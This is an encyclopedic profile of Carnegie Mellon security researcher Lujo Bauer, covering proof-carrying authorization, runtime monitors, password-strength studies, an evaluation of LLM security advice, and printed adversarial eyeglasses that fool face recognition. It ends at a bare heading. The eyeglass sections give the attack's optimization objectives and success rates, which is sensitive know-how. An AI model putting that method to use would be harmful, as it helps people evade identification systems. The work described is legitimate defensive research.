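# Lujo Bauer: career, security research and public positions on AI

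## Career, honors and the early work on access control

Lujo Bauer ("loo-yo") is a computer security researcher and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with appointments in Electrical and Computer Engineering and in the Software and Societal Systems Department, part of the School of Computer Science. He first worked on formal logic, then studied how people handle passwords and privacy settings, and later studied attacks on machine-learning systems. His most recent research tests AI programs that attack and defend emulated networks.

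Bauer earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Yale in 1997 and a doctorate at Princeton in 2003, according to the University of Pittsburgh's biography *Lujo Bauer*. He signed his thesis, *Access Control for the Web via Proof-Carrying Authorization* (2003), as Ljudevit Bauer. In the acknowledgments, he names Andrew Appel as his adviser and Edward Felten as a collaborator. Appel and Felten had introduced the underlying idea, and both helped develop the thesis's logic. Bauer, Felten and Michael Schneider worked on the prototype.

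According to The Org's *Lujo Bauer*, Bauer joined Carnegie Mellon University in April 2004, rose from systems scientist through two research professorships to associate professor, and became full professor in July 2019. The profile is an unsigned directory entry and so weaker evidence than a university record, but it is consistent with a Carnegie Mellon news page that lists him as associate research professor in October 2013. He has also directed the Cyber Autonomy Research Center at CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. CyLab (2025) reported in *CyLab Year-in-Review* that he and Vyas Sekar co-direct its Future Enterprise Security Initiative, and that he led the committee that screened candidates in CyLab's university-wide search for security and privacy faculty.

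Sekar is Bauer's main collaborator on network attacks. Michael Reiter has worked with him on access control for doors, face recognition and malware. Bauer has also worked with Lorrie Faith Cranor and Nicolas Christin on passwords, and with Limin Jia on how information leaks through browsers, phones and smart homes. Among the former doctoral students listed on his homepage, *Lujo Bauer*, Michelle Mazurek went to the University of Maryland, Mahmood Sharif to Tel Aviv University, Sruti Bhagavatula to Northwestern and Keane Lucas to the AI company Anthropic.

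Bauer chaired the programs of two leading security conferences, NDSS in 2014 and IEEE Security and Privacy in 2015. The best-known prizes on his publication list, *Lujo Bauer's Publications*, went to password research. A 2012 paper won an IEEE Test of Time award in 2023, and other papers won best-paper awards at USENIX Security in 2016 and at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in 2017. He shared these prizes with his co-authors, eight of them on the 2012 paper. In 2021 he was on a team that won a US Defense Department grant to study cybersecurity teams of people and bots, as Tkacik (2021) reported in *CyLab researchers awarded MURI grant to study human-bot teams*.

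Much of the later research concerns attacks on programs that learn from data. A classifier is a program, usually trained on examples, that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "malware" or "harmless". A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text that responds to prompts and can control other software. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and a claim that a system is secure means little without one.

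### Proof-carrying authorization

Bauer's first large project was in access control, which means deciding who may use which resource and enforcing that decision. In the early 2000s, websites usually did this with a password, followed by a cookie so that the user didn't have to type it again. Some universities used one central login for all their sites. This separated authentication (establishing who someone is) from authorization (deciding what that person may do), but it worked only where every server trusted the same login service. Servers at different universities did not share that trust, and the access rules still referred to users by identity.

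More flexible systems existed, but each had its own fixed idea of delegation, the passing of a privilege from one party to another. In the certificate scheme SPKI/SDSI, a yes-or-no flag determines whether the recipient may pass the privilege on. In PolicyMaker, the security policy must explicitly approve any further delegation. Bauer notes in his thesis that either choice may suit some situations but neither suits all. Appel and Felten had therefore built on higher-order logic, a general logic that allows statements about all statements, and left each application to define delegation. The result is proof-carrying authorization, a form of access control in which the requester sends a logical proof that the request is allowed and the server only checks the proof.

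The basic statement has the form "A says F". Here A is a principal, meaning a person, machine or role that can make statements, and F is a formula. When A signs F with a private cryptographic key, a rule of the logic turns the valid signature into "A says F". In the web system that they built on this idea, Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, defined the operator this way:

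A says F ≡ ∃G. A(G) ∧ (G → F)

Read A(G) as "A has affirmed G". Then A says F whenever A has affirmed some statement G from which F follows. Delegation needs one more definition:

A speaksfor B ≡ ∀F. (A says F) → (B says F)

If A speaks for B, anything A says carries B's authority. Principals can also create local names. For example, a university registrar can create the name registrar.cs101 for the students in a course and sign a statement for each student that the student's key speaks for that name.

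This generality makes higher-order logic undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine the truth of every statement in it. A server that had to work out for itself whether a set of credentials justified access might never reach an answer. Checking a finished proof is much easier, because the server only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. So the client, the party that wants access, has to find the proof.

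The client can construct the proof because it needs only a few rules about "says" and "speaksfor", not the whole logic. For a set of rules that restricted, there is a procedure that finds a proof whenever one exists. Because the rules are derived from the core logic, two universities can use different notions of delegation and still check each other's proofs, as long as each proof includes the definitions it uses.

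### A page for enrolled students

Bob, a professor, has put up a web page about a midterm exam in his course CS101. Only students in the course may read it, and only after 8 P.M., because one of them is still taking the exam. Bob does not want to keep a class list, and the registrar already has one. At 9 P.M. Alice, who is enrolled, asks for the page.

1. The server answers with a challenge: prove "server says goal(page, session)". The goal formula means that access to the page is acceptable, and "session" is a random string that ties the proof to this visit.
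2. Alice's software signs the goal with her key, which yields "Alice says goal(page, session)". It looks for a proof and fails, since nothing yet connects Alice's word to the server's.
3. It asks the server who may read the page. Back comes a signed rule: if it is not before 8 P.M., and registrar.cs101 says goal(page, session), then goal(page, session).
4. From the registrar's site it fetches another signed statement: until the end of the semester, Alice speaksfor registrar.cs101.
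5. Now the pieces fit. Alice says the goal and speaks for registrar.cs101, so registrar.cs101 says the goal. It is past 8 P.M. Both conditions of the server's rule hold, the goal follows from a statement that the server has affirmed, and by the definition above "server says goal(page, session)" is proved.
6. Alice's software sends the proof, the server checks it, and the page appears.

Bob's rule never mentions Alice, and the registrar needs to know nothing about the page.

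The 2002 system did all this with ordinary browsers and web servers. A proxy, a small program on the user's machine, held the user's key and handled the exchange without involving the browser. An add-on to the web server issued challenges and checked proofs. The signed facts could be stored on any web server. Each public key came with web addresses where its owner published further facts, and the proxy followed these addresses one level at a time, retrying the proof after each round.

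Bauer and colleagues also limited what the exchange revealed. The server issued a separate challenge for each folder on the path to a page, so a client learned the rules for a folder's contents only after proving it was allowed to enter the folder. The server sent the same challenge whether or not the page existed, which kept strangers from probing for file names. The checker accepted only signatures and the current time as axioms, and the server verified both itself. Otherwise, a client could have submitted the desired conclusion as an axiom.

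The team timed Alice's request under several conditions:

| Situation | Time to fetch the page |
|---|---|
| First visit, nothing stored | 3.2 seconds |
| Site visited before, one new fact needed | 1 second |
| All needed facts already stored | 0.6 seconds |
| Valid session from an earlier visit to the page | 0.175 seconds |
| Page with no access control | 0.05 seconds |

A protected page on a familiar site thus took about twenty times as long as an open one, and the team expected each extra link in a chain of delegations to add about 0.6 seconds. They still judged the system fast enough for real use. They attributed part of the delay to their proof-finding software, a general-purpose tool that they estimated was more than ten times slower than necessary. The measurements cover only one example, without the condition about 8 P.M. They show that the design ran at a tolerable speed for a short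 proof, but not how it would have handled heavy traffic or long chains.

An accepted proof guarantees only that permission follows, by the rules of the core logic, from statements signed with particular keys and from the server's own clock. It doesn't guarantee that those statements are true. If the registrar enrolls the wrong person, a thief copies Alice's key, or Bob writes a looser rule than he meant to, the server will still accept a valid proof and serve the page. A stolen session string can be enough to get in without any proof, so the system sent it only over encrypted connections. The guarantee also depends on the checker being correct. Bauer and colleagues used Twelf, a large toolkit for working with logics, and acknowledged that a small dedicated checker would leave fewer places for a dangerous bug.

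### Grey: proofs that open doors

At Carnegie Mellon, Bauer and a new group of colleagues applied the approach they had used for web pages to office doors. Their system, Grey, let people use an ordinary smartphone to open doors, use computer resources and pass those rights on to others. *Device-enabled authorization in the Grey system* (Bauer, Garriss and colleagues, 2005) described an installation in progress on more than 65 doors across two floors, for roughly 150 people. Slow proofs matter more at a door than on a web page, and in related research Bauer, Scott Garriss and Reiter studied how to spread the search for a proof over several devices.

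According to Bauer's slides, *Smartphone based Access Control*, the group then followed 19 users for a year, through repeated interviews and the system's logs, to learn whether people would accept such a system at all. In *Lessons learned from the deployment of a smartphone-based access-control system*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2007) reported failures, misunderstandings and unintended uses, and traced them to familiar principles of usability. They also found network effects, meaning that the system's value to one person depends on how many others use it. Delegating access, for example, is of little use if the colleague at the door has no Grey phone.

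None of this was apparent from the logic, because a proof system can be sound even when its users misunderstand what it does. Discovering those misunderstandings requires watching people use real doors over time. In *Comparing Access-Control Technologies*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues complained that researchers had put great effort into designing expressive access-control languages but very little into testing them with real users or asking what policies those users wanted.

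In *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2008) compared the access policies that a group of office users ideally wanted with those the same users had put in place using metal keys and using Grey, the phone-based system. Users came closer to their ideal with Grey, in both accuracy and security, though each system fell short in places. The comparison is a fair test of whether flexible delegation meets a real need, because it measures both technologies against the users' own wishes. It is weaker as a forecast for a hospital or a large company, because the study covered only one kind of workplace and the people who had built Grey also evaluated it.

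### Monitors that halt and monitors that edit

Access control determines whether a request is allowed, but a program that passes that check can still misbehave once it runs. Bauer had already begun to work on this problem at Princeton with Jay Ligatti and David Walker. They studied runtime enforcement, which means watching a program as it runs and stopping or altering actions that would break a policy. Their joint papers on Bauer's publication list run from *More Enforceable Security Policies* in 2002, through *Edit automata* in 2005, to two journal papers in 2009.

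The theory treats a running program as a sequence of actions, and a policy as a rule that sorts sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The simplest monitor inspects each action before it takes effect and either lets it through or halts the program. This is enough to enforce many policies. If the rule is "never send anything over the network after reading the secret file", for example, the forbidden step is easy to recognize, and the monitor halts the program just before it.

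Suppose instead that a program deals with a shop, and the policy requires it to pay for whatever it takes, so "take" is acceptable only if "pay" follows. A monitor that can only halt programs has to decide at "take", before it is clear whether the program will pay. If it allows the action, the program may quit without paying, and halting can no longer prevent the violation. If it halts the program, it may stop one that was about to pay.

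An edit automaton is a monitor that can also suppress and insert actions. When "take" arrives, the automaton suppresses it and keeps a record. If "pay" comes next, the automaton inserts the missing "take" and lets "pay" follow. If the program ends first, "take" never happens. The output is therefore either "take, pay" or nothing, and the policy allows both. The monitor's output always obeys the policy, and a program that would have obeyed it anyway gets the same result as it would have without a monitor. For this policy, no monitor that can only halt programs can meet both requirements.

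Bauer, Ligatti and Walker put the idea into practice with Polymer, a language and system in which programmers write such monitors for Java programs and build complex policies out of simple ones. Combining policies becomes difficult once monitors can edit a program's actions, because policies that are each correct alone can interfere with each other. One policy may insert an action that another forbids, or suppress an action that another depends on.

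The proofs about edit automata assume an idealized machine in which every relevant action passes through the monitor, the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and holding back an action does not disturb the program. The last assumption is the most likely to fail in the shop example. If the program waits for "take" to return a price before it pays, and the monitor waits for "pay" before it releases "take", both wait forever and an honest customer cannot complete the purchase.

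## Studies of passwords and security advice

After the Grey trials, much of Bauer's research moved into usable security, the study of how people use security tools and how to design tools they can use correctly. He worked mainly on passwords. Organizations had long set composition rules, which require, for example, a digit, a symbol and a capital letter, believing these rules made passwords harder to guess, but they had little data on how people responded to them. *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a user who wants "password" and types "Password1!" when a site demands more. That satisfies the rule, but an attacker who knows the habit will try it early.

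Lists of leaked passwords cannot settle how well a password rule works, because the leaked passwords that happen to satisfy the rule come from people who chose complexity without being told to. In 2012, Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues, including Bauer, Cranor and Christin, measured the difference in *Guess again (and again and again)*. They compared 1,000 passwords that people had created under a strict rule with 206 that met the same rule but were created under other rules. Cracking software guessed 40.9% of the first set and 25.8% of the second. Filtering a leaked list can therefore make a rule look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people the rule and studying the passwords they create.

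The group had begun to do this in *Of Passwords and People* (Egelman, Komanduri and colleagues, 2011), which concluded that several common beliefs about password composition and strength were wrong. The study compared five policies, according to a summary by IGERT, a US graduate-training program, and had a sample of 5,000 users, according to IT Business Edge's article *Of Passwords and People* (2011). It measured strength by entropy, a statistic for how unpredictable a set of passwords is. Entropy doesn't measure what an administrator usually wants to know, which is how many accounts an attacker will break into with a given amount of effort.

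### Guess numbers

A password's guess number is how many guesses a given cracking method makes before reaching it. How high that number must be for the password to be safe depends on the threat model. Sites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled form that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. An attacker who steals the file of hashes can guess offline by hashing each candidate and comparing the result with the stolen hashes. At 10 billion guesses per second, 100 trillion guesses (10^14) take under three hours. An attacker who has to use the login page is much slower. If the site allows 10 guesses per second, a million guesses (10^6) take about 28 hours, and most sites would notice long before that.

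The speed of offline guessing depends on the hardware and on how slow the site's hash function is. In 2012, Kelley and colleagues assumed that one computer could make 10 billion guesses in roughly a day. At that rate, 100 trillion guesses would take about 27 years. NIST now assumes that attackers can compute many billions of hashes per second.

Running a cracking program for trillions of guesses was impractical for a research group, so Kelley and colleagues calculated each password's guess number, its place in the program's list of guesses. Their simpler method tries characters in order of how often they occur in known passwords. For a password of three lowercase letters, each wrong first letter adds 26 × 26 = 676 guesses, each wrong second letter adds 26, and each wrong third letter adds one. If the right letters are the third, first and fifth tried in their positions, the program makes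 2 × 676 + 0 × 26 + 4 = 1,356 wrong guesses, so the guess number is 1,357.

The stronger method, by Matt Weir and colleagues, learns patterns such as "six letters, then two digits" and fills in the most probable ones first. For this method, the calculator adds up the sizes of all groups of guesses more probable than the password's own group, then finds the password's place within that group. This took days on a cluster of 64 machines and produced tables of up to 1.3 terabytes each.

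### Length against complexity

Kelley and colleagues tested seven sets of password rules on 12,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers asked most participants to imagine that attackers had broken into their email provider and that they needed a new password. They typed one in, answered a survey, and were asked to return two days later to log in again. The table gives the results for four of the seven sets against an attacker who had trained on public word lists and a sample of the study's own passwords.

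| Rule | Guessed after a billion tries | Guessed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 characters | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| At least 8 characters, not on a list of five billion likely guesses | 2.9% | 31.0% |
| At least 8 characters with all four character types, no dictionary word | 1.4% | 26.4% |
| At least 16 characters | 9.5% | 14.6% |

The complex rule gave better protection against an attacker with few guesses, but the 16-character rule was better against one who could make a trillion or more. NIST's 2006 rule of thumb had rated both at 30 bits of entropy. In a large subset of the same data, the team had also found the 16-character rule easier on users by many measures, so it recommended length.

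Sixteen-character rules were rare at the time and nobody had built cracking tools for them, so part of their advantage may have come from attackers being unprepared. The same experiments give some reason to suspect this, because training on passwords from the study helped the attacker far more against the three hardest rules than against the easy ones.

### Meters and a neural network that fits in a browser

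A strength meter, the colored bar beside a password field, encourages users to choose stronger passwords instead of requiring them to. Bauer and colleagues tested meters in an online experiment published in 2012. A meter needs an accurate estimate of strength, but many used rough formulas whose results contradicted measured guess numbers. Meters couldn't use a terabyte-sized table either, because they have to respond while the user types.

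In 2016, William Melicher, Bauer and others removed this obstacle with a neural-network model. It is a recurrent network that reads a password one character at a time and, at each step, gives a probability for every possible next character. The probability of "cat" is the probability of starting with "c", multiplied by the probabilities of "a" after "c", "t" after "ca", and the password ending after "cat". An ideal attacker tries the most probable passwords first, so a password's guess number is roughly the number of passwords to which the model gives a higher probability.

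There are too many passwords more probable than the target to list, but a sample is enough to estimate their number. The method draws n random passwords from the model and counts each one with probability p as about 1/(n × p) passwords. Adding these counts for every sampled password more probable than the target gives the estimate. With 1,000 draws, a sampled password of probability one in a billion counts as about a million passwords. A developer can do the sampling in advance and ship only a short table that converts probabilities into guess numbers. The network was small enough to run in a web page, so it could score a password on the user's own machine without sending unfinished attempts to a server.

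The 2017 data-driven meter showed users such estimates, along with written advice on improving the password. When the group used this design in later experiments, most participants said they had followed the advice and cared about the bar's rating. These are self-reports, and every participant in the later experiments had a meter, so the results do not isolate its effect.

### The 2020 recommendations

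The group had earlier studied length, character types, blocklists and meters mostly one at a time. In *Practical Recommendations for Stronger, More Usable Passwords*, Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2020) tested them in combination, in two experiments that began with almost 10,000 people. They also tested a newer kind of rule, minimum strength, which rejects any password that an attacker is estimated to need too few guesses to crack. To imitate an expert attacker, they ran several cracking methods on each password and used the lowest number of guesses.

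| Rule | Guessed within a million | Guessed within 100 trillion | Median time to create | Found it annoying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Summer 2019* | | | | |
| 8 characters | 6.3% | 48.2% | 86 s | 28% |
| 8 characters, all four types | 5.4% | 48.4% | 84 s | 35% |
| 8 characters, no five-character piece of a common leaked password | 0% | 24.4% | 139 s | 47% |
| *Fall 2019* | | | | |
| Carnegie Mellon's own policy | 1.6% | 37.9% | 98 s | 42% |
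| 8 characters, not among 555 million leaked passwords | 0.7% | 43.0% | 83 s | 33% |
| 8 characters, guess number of at least 10 billion | 0.5% | 31.7% | 109 s | 38% |
| 12 characters, guess number of at least 10 billion | 0.3% | 19.8% | 95 s | 38% |

Requiring all four character types made passwords essentially no harder to guess. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because people now tend to exceed the minimum anyway and because cracking tools have improved most against complex passwords. When passwords were also checked against the list of 555 million leaked passwords, the four-type rule made them easier to guess, with 50.6% guessed within 100 trillion tries, compared with 43.0% without the rule. Perhaps weak but complex passwords appear less often in leaks, so the list misses them.

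For accounts that need protection against offline attacks, the team recommended the last rule in the table, which has no blocklist and no required character types. A blocklist can protect well enough against online guessing, depending on how it is implemented. A list of about 96,000 common passwords hardly helped when the site looked only for exact matches, but it worked once the site removed digits and symbols before comparing, so that "monkey123!" counted as "monkey".

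Dinei Florêncio and colleagues had argued that much of this effort is wasted. They reasoned that a password that survives a million guesses is safe from online attack, but must survive 100 trillion to withstand an offline attack, so any strength between those limits burdens users without protecting them. Tan and colleagues replied that people reuse passwords on less careful sites, that slow hashing reduces the number of guesses an offline attacker can make, and that requiring strength between the two limits also leads more users to choose passwords that exceed the upper one. Their data support this last point for a minimum of 10 billion guesses. With a minimum of 100 million, though, 40.2% of passwords still fell within 100 trillion guesses, about the same as with the better blocklists. Even under the recommended rule, a determined attacker would recover one in five passwords.

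### Do these passwords resemble real ones?

One weakness of all these experiments is that participants were paid less than a dollar or two to make passwords for accounts that did not exist. The problem extends well beyond passwords. *Risk Representation in Usable Privacy and Security Research*, by Distler, Fassl and colleagues, reviews how researchers make participants feel that something is at stake, starting from 633 conference papers.

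Kelley and colleagues checked their method in two ways. First, they told some participants only that the password would link their survey answers. These participants chose weaker passwords than those who imagined a compromised email account, so imagined stakes change behavior, though this result doesn't show that they change it as much as real ones. Second, the team surveyed 280 users of Carnegie Mellon's email system, which had a strict composition rule. Of the users surveyed, 59% said they wrote their password down, compared with 52% of study participants under the same rule and at most 37% under any other.

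The more direct reply is that, in earlier comparisons cited by Tan and colleagues, passwords collected through Mechanical Turk resembled those people had created for real, high-value accounts. The main findings are also comparisons, so if every participant is a little careless, the percentages shift but the ranking of the rules may well stay the same. The ranking could change if carelessness depended on the rule, for instance if people put up with a tedious rule for their bank but not for a survey. Dropout may be a sign of this, since 26% of participants under the five-character blocklist left before finishing the first session, compared with 12% under the milder blocklist. Evidence on memory is weaker still, because the 2020 analysis of recall excluded people who reused or stored their password, which left fewer than half of those who returned.

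Bauer has also studied how researchers in his field use statistics. In *Misuse, Misreporting, Misinterpretation of Statistical Methods in Usable Privacy and Security Papers*, Tang, Bauer and Christin (2025) reviewed ten editions of SOUPS, a leading conference on usable privacy and security, spanning 20 years. They found 121 papers that used significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. In 23% of these papers, the tests did not properly account for samples that depend on each other. If 100 people each rate five screens, for example, the 500 ratings are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent will find effects too easily. More of the papers, 58%, had the less serious problem of leaving out information that a reader would need to check a claim.

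Tang and colleagues identified potentially invalid claims, but those claims may still be true. The 2012 and 2020 password experiments avoid the dependence problem because each participant made one password under one rule. Both analyses also used corrections for multiple comparisons.

### What US guidance adopted

Current US guidance has dropped composition rules, which require passwords to mix character types. Sites that follow NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) may not impose such rules or make users change passwords on a schedule. They must require at least 15 characters if a password alone protects the account, and at least eight if the user also needs a second factor such as a code or a device. They must also check new passwords against a blocklist.

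NIST's guidelines cite three papers that Bauer co-authored. They cite the 2011 and 2012 papers for the statement that length is a primary factor in password strength, and a 2017 paper on blocklists for the advice to guide users after a rejection so that they don't just add a character to the rejected password. They cite a 2010 study by Weir and colleagues for the claim that people respond predictably to composition rules. So Bauer's group was one of several sources for the change.

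NIST did not adopt all of the 2020 recommendations. It has no minimum-strength rule, and it tells sites to compare the entire password with the blocklist, not pieces of it. That seems to rule out stripping digits and symbols before the comparison, and the smaller list hardly worked without that step. NIST also warns against very large lists, arguing that limits on login attempts already hold back online attackers. The two positions are compatible if a site enforces a limit far below a million guesses. If it doesn't, the experiments support using the larger list.

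### Security advice from language models

People also ask chatbots security questions, where no other users can correct a bad answer as they might on a forum. Kim, Wu and colleagues, including Bauer and Christin, studied these questions in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026). They used three LLMs voting by majority to find 14,727 English prompts about security and privacy in WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations with LLMs. In a check against human labels, 98% of the prompts this classifier picked were about security or privacy, and it found 86% of all such prompts.

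The researchers read 450 of the prompts closely. A third asked for general knowledge, about 12% asked for help with defense ("Is Temu the shopping app safe?"), and 7% asked for help with attacks or with evading restrictions. The sample had 50 prompts from each of nine topics, so these shares don't describe the whole collection, in which the largest topic has over fourteen times as many prompts as the smallest.

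Kim and colleagues put 270 requests for advice to five LLMs, ten times each. For each request, two LLMs drafted a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and two researchers revised it. Three LLMs then graded every answer from 1 to 10. An average of 7 or more over the ten runs counted as good enough. A separate program checked whether the key sentences from each pair of runs supported or contradicted each other.

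| Model | Mean grade | Prompts with good enough answers | Prompts answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

Llama 4 gave the most consistent answers but also the worst, so the team wants researchers to report both consistency and quality. In one error, it interpreted "dox" (to publish someone's private details) as the antibiotic doxycycline. The commercial models sometimes gave good answers that disagreed. Asked whether HTTPS makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 listed two guarantees in one answer, encryption and proof of the site's domain, but gave encryption as the only guarantee in another. Both answers correctly rejected the idea that HTTPS makes a site trustworthy, so the disagreement probably wouldn't have harmed a user.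 The paper is unclear about where this example came from, because its main text presents the two answers as graded runs while its appendix places them outside the formal test.

LLM graders made it possible to apply the same checklists to 13,500 answers, far more than experts could have read with equal care. The gap between Llama 4 and the commercial models is reliable, because all three graders placed Llama 4 last by a wide margin. The order of the commercial models is not reliable, because those models, GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7, were also the graders, and GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest marks. Averaging the three graders' marks reduces that bias but cannot remove errors that the graders share. On questions of judgment, their marks differed even for identical text. For one prompt about sending pornography to strangers, Gemini 3.1 marked Llama 4 as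 failing to refuse in four of ten runs, GPT 5.5 in three and Claude 4.7 in one.

The results are also not a general ranking of commercial against open-weight models, because the commercial ones ran with web search and extended reasoning on, while the team chose the open ones partly to fit its four graphics processors. No users took part in the grading, so a high mark does not mean that users would understand or follow the advice.

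## Attacks on face recognition, malware detectors and chatbots

While the password research continued, Bauer began to study attacks on classifiers. Two research groups had already shown that small, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, even when a person saw no difference. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. To create one from an image, an attacker who knows the network's internals can calculate how each pixel affects the output, shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, and repeat.

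Most of this early work assumed that the attacker could edit the image file, but someone in front of a camera can change only their own appearance. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter asked whether such a person could still fool a face recognition system without looking suspicious. They considered both dodging, where the attacker wants to be mistaken for anyone else, and impersonation, where the attacker wants to be mistaken for one chosen person. Impersonation is harder because only one wrong answer will do.

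The team first edited every pixel of the face in the image file. This worked in every attempt, for both goals, against a network that recognized 2,622 celebrities. But the attack would not have survived printing, because the edits averaged only 1.7 units of color per pixel, while printing and scanning an image introduced errors that averaged 22.9 units.

### Glasses from an inkjet printer

The team therefore confined the changes to the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. To find the frame colors r for impersonating a target t, their software looked for the lowest value of this sum:

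Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The first term sums the loss over a set of photos x of the wearer, each with the colored frames added. The loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to the target. Using many photos favors colors that still work when the wearer's pose or expression changes a little. The software also shifted and tilted the frames slightly at each step, because real glasses move.

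TV stands for total variation, which adds up the color differences between neighboring pixels. Penalizing it favors smooth patterns, which look more natural and avoid the abrupt changes that cameras don't capture accurately. NPS, the non-printability score, penalizes colors that the printer cannot produce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances to all the colors in a printable set, so a pixel that matches any one of them scores zero. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties. For dodging, the first term changes so that the software raises the loss for the wearer's own identity.

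Printing the front of the frames on glossy photo paper with an ordinary inkjet printer cost the team about 22 cents. They then cut it out and attached it to real glasses. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* wrongly describes these as 3D-printed sunglasses frames. The team did use 3D-printed frames in its next study, but the pattern was again on paper fixed to the front.

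Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer wore the glasses themselves. The team adapted the celebrity network into two new networks that recognized 10 and 143 people and identified about 97% of ordinary test photos correctly. Both networks could recognize the three wearers, because dodging can only be tested on someone the system would otherwise recognize. The table gives the share of each wearer's photos in which the attack succeeded. The last column counts only photos in which the target's probability passed a cutoff that an operator might set to reject doubtful matches.

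| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.2% | Sharif | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | Sharif | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
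| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Sharif needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to dodge recognition by the smaller network. The standard frames failed in every photo. The team suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him because he was the only person who wore them in the training photos.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Each wearer posed for 30 to 50 photos per session, at a fixed distance, with a neutral expression, in a room without exterior windows. Photos from one session share the same glasses, face and light, so the impersonation results are closer to six trials than to two hundred. Four of the six impersonations worked most of the time, and the other two failed completely once the cutoff applied. These results show that the attack is possible in a controlled indoor setting, such as a door with a camera,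 but they are not enough to estimate how often it would work on a street.

The wearers also had full knowledge of the networks. To test whether an attack could work without that knowledge, Sharif and colleagues attacked Face++, a commercial service that returned only its three most likely matches and their scores. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each. These attacks used only image files, though, and targeted a version of the service trained to recognize just ten people.

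### A network that designs the frames

The 2016 paper left open whether people would find the glasses suspicious. "Looks like ordinary eyewear" has no formula, so Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, had a neural network learn it from examples. Their generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a frame pattern. A second network, the discriminator D, learns from 16,680 images based on real designs to estimate whether a pattern is real. The face recognizer is a third network, which stays unchanged. Training adjusts the generator to lower this sum:

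Σ log(1 − D(G(z))) − κ · Σ success(x + G(z))

The first part falls as the discriminator rates more of the patterns as real. "Success" measures how far the recognizer's probabilities have moved toward the wrong answer the attacker wants, and κ balances the two aims. One trained generator can produce many different frames.

The same three people wore the resulting glasses in front of four face-recognition networks, two of each of two designs. On average, dodging worked in 97% of video frames and impersonation in 68%. Success rates for individual impersonations ranged from 3%, for Bhagavatula as Daniel Radcliffe, to 100%. Bauer's four impersonation rates were 88%, 28%, 65% and 99%.

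The impersonation average is too high because it includes only the last target for each wearer and network. When an attempt failed, the team drew another target at random. The wearers tried 22 targets to get these 12 results. If the ten abandoned targets count as complete failures, the average falls to about 37%.

The team also tried the 2016 method on the new networks. Its success rate was 67% for dodging and 31% for impersonation, compared with averages of 96% and 68% in the original experiment. Part of the drop probably came from the team adding ordinary frames to many of the training photos so that glasses alone would no longer confuse the networks. The newer attack still worked despite this training.

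Two of the earlier limits became less severe. Under a lamp that varied the light from dim corridor to bright shop levels, dodging worked in 96% of video frames and impersonation in 61%, though the wearers kept their heads still. Dodging could also work without knowledge of the exact network. Between 20% and 52% of the video frames that fooled one network design also fooled the other, depending on the direction of transfer and the size of the network. *FACESEC*, a 2021 study of five face recognition systems, found that an attacker without direct access gains much more from knowing a network's architecture than from knowing its training data.

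To test whether the glasses looked real, Sharif and colleagues asked 301 people to label frame patterns as real or computer-generated. Participants labeled as real 61% of the real designs, 45% of the generator's wearable designs and 34% of those made with the 2016 method. The newer designs were therefore less conspicuous than the 2016 ones, but people could still tell them from real designs more often than chance would explain. Participants saw flat pictures of frames that all had the same shape, not a person wearing them, so the study does not show whether a guard would notice the glasses.

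### Do physical attacks still work?

The networks in these experiments are now old, and the physical tests did not include anti-spoofing software, which looks for signs that a camera is seeing a mask, a photo or another disguise. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, credits the 2016 paper with founding research on physical attacks against face recognition. It also reports that flat accessories are easier for anti-spoofing software to detect and work less well against commercial systems. Attacks that model the face in three dimensions have done better. In physical tests described in the survey, they got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems.

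Research on open models has also found face recognition vulnerable to physical attacks. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch, designed using only a model's output scores, that fooled a state-of-the-art model in physical tests. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a reflection lays another person's features over the attacker's face. It had a high success rate against five open-source recognition models and also fooled software meant to detect spoofing. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites evidence that state-of-the-art systems are highly vulnerable to faces printed on T-shirts.

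The weakness that Bauer's group demonstrated therefore remains, but paper glasses are probably no longer a good way to exploit it. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), the newer methods often require special fabrication and equipment, or a design tailored to one person.

### Small changes that people can see

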